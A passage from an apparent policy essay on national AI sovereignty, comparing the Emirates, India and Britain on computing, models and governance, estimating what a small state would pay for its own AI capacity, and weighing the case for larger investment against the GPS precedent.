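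The Emirates does well on the rows for chips and use. It has also published several open-weight models, including Falcon and Jais. Aldane reports in *UAE creates dedicated AI and data authority* that the government plans to bring public data, AI and digital services under one authority, which could make connecting records much easier. The country is weak on independent checks on the government, and it depends on Washington. After the American chip restrictions of 2023, the Emirates moved closer to American suppliers, and Joshi concludes that this replaced some of its reliance on Beijing with more reliance on Washington.

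India has more engineers of its own and has put more effort into its own languages. The state-supported developer Sarvam aims to cover all 22 official languages. Joshi reports that rural patients use Sarvam's model to get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. This is the right kind of evidence, but to judge capacity we would also need the number of patients and some measure of whether the advice was correct. The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* also credits India with new governance guidelines.

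India's obvious shortage is computing power. If its 38,000 chips were all as fast as the B300 and served only officials, as in our earlier example, they could support about 1.9 million workers. In practice, researchers and start-ups share them. In February 2026 India agreed to host an 8-exaflop supercomputer, which will use chips from the American company Cerebras and be paid for by the Emirati company G42. Indian law will govern the machine, and the data will stay in the country. This is a sensible way to get missing capacity from abroad, but it belongs in the last column of the checklist until the machine is running.

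Britain is strongest at testing, where it may well lead the world. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold within a year. Much of that growth came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, roughly what our service for 100,000 officials would need. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026.

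Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because it can't guarantee its access to American models. That seems too generous to Britain, because guaranteed access to the best American model wouldn't replace the government's outdated systems or fill its vacant technical posts. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2025) adds that Britain's excellent research mostly builds capabilities for foreign businesses, and that public spending deepens the country's dependence when it should reduce it.

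All three countries could use available models more reliably with better administration. Each has made a reasonable start on national control but depends on American chips. CNAS counts India and the United Kingdom, along with South Korea and Taiwan, among the few places with working programmes in computing, models and data. None of the three is close to producing a frontier model, and the British government doesn't claim otherwise in its official plans.

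### What a small state would pay

For a state that starts with little or nothing, Woodward and Rogoyski give these rough ranges:

| What the state gets | Cost |
|---|---|
| Its own machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of its data, and the legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions |
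| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and priorities | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing, and training for people who run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Suppose a country of five million people spends $100 million on machines, $10 million on two adapted models and $30 million a year on testing and specialists. That comes to $230 million over four years.

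The ranges leave out the cost of ordinary officials' time. If 100,000 officials earn $20,000 a year and spend a tenth of one year learning and reorganising their work, that adds $200 million. The total is then $430 million, or about $108 million a year, which is 0.2 percent of the country's output if it produces $10,000 per person. Most governments could afford this. But a country of 200,000 people needs nearly as many testers and engineers as one of five million, so very small states should share them with their neighbours.

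Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds up the parts that matter most to it and relies on several partners for the rest. Brookings (2026) suggests first mapping the country's dependencies at each layer, from minerals and energy to applications, and treats talent and governance as necessary for every layer. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), published by the Tony Blair Institute, describes a trade-off between control, access to the best technology and a coherent national policy. It calls for some domestic computing for health care and national security but argues that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use what is available. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. The institute's advice to rely on global suppliers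 therefore deserves some caution, though the evidence from factories and offices is consistent with it.

### The case for spending more

Satellite navigation is the best precedent for a larger national investment. The United States let the world use GPS but deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think that promises about AI are even less credible, because private firms control the models and the US government has already forced one off the market. But a state would have to keep paying for an AI equivalent of Galileo, Europe's system, because a frontier model is out of date within months, while a navigation satellite works for many years.

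A large investor may also get better terms, because it has leverage that a country merely buying tokens lacks. Joshi describes how the Emirates has gained influence in Washington by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms.

Training a model below the frontier can be cheap. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion weights, in about 73 days. At $3 per chip per hour, the computing would have cost about $8 million even if all 1,536 chips ran the whole time. That excludes staff, data and failed experiments, which may have cost much more. South Korea now has a team that has trained a large model from scratch. If foreign developers stopped publishing their weights, that team would be worth far more than the model it made. About 40 percent of the model projects in CNAS's index now start from scratch, partly because governments fear being cut off from foreign models.

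Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a state with limited resources almost certainly gets more protection today from spending on basic computer security than from spending on training models. They are probably right about most small states. The argument is weaker for South Korea, Japan or the European Union as a whole, which can afford both.

Kremer's formula suggests that a larger investment in chips makes more sense when a country's other capacities are strong. More chips raise S, the amount a country could produce if it did everything perfectly, and the other capacities determine what share of S it actually produces. Country A, with its untrained users, gets 7 percent. A country that scores 0.9 on all four capacities gets 66 percent, so each additional data centre is worth about nine times as much to it as to Country A. Country A should therefore train its officials before it builds another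 data centre.
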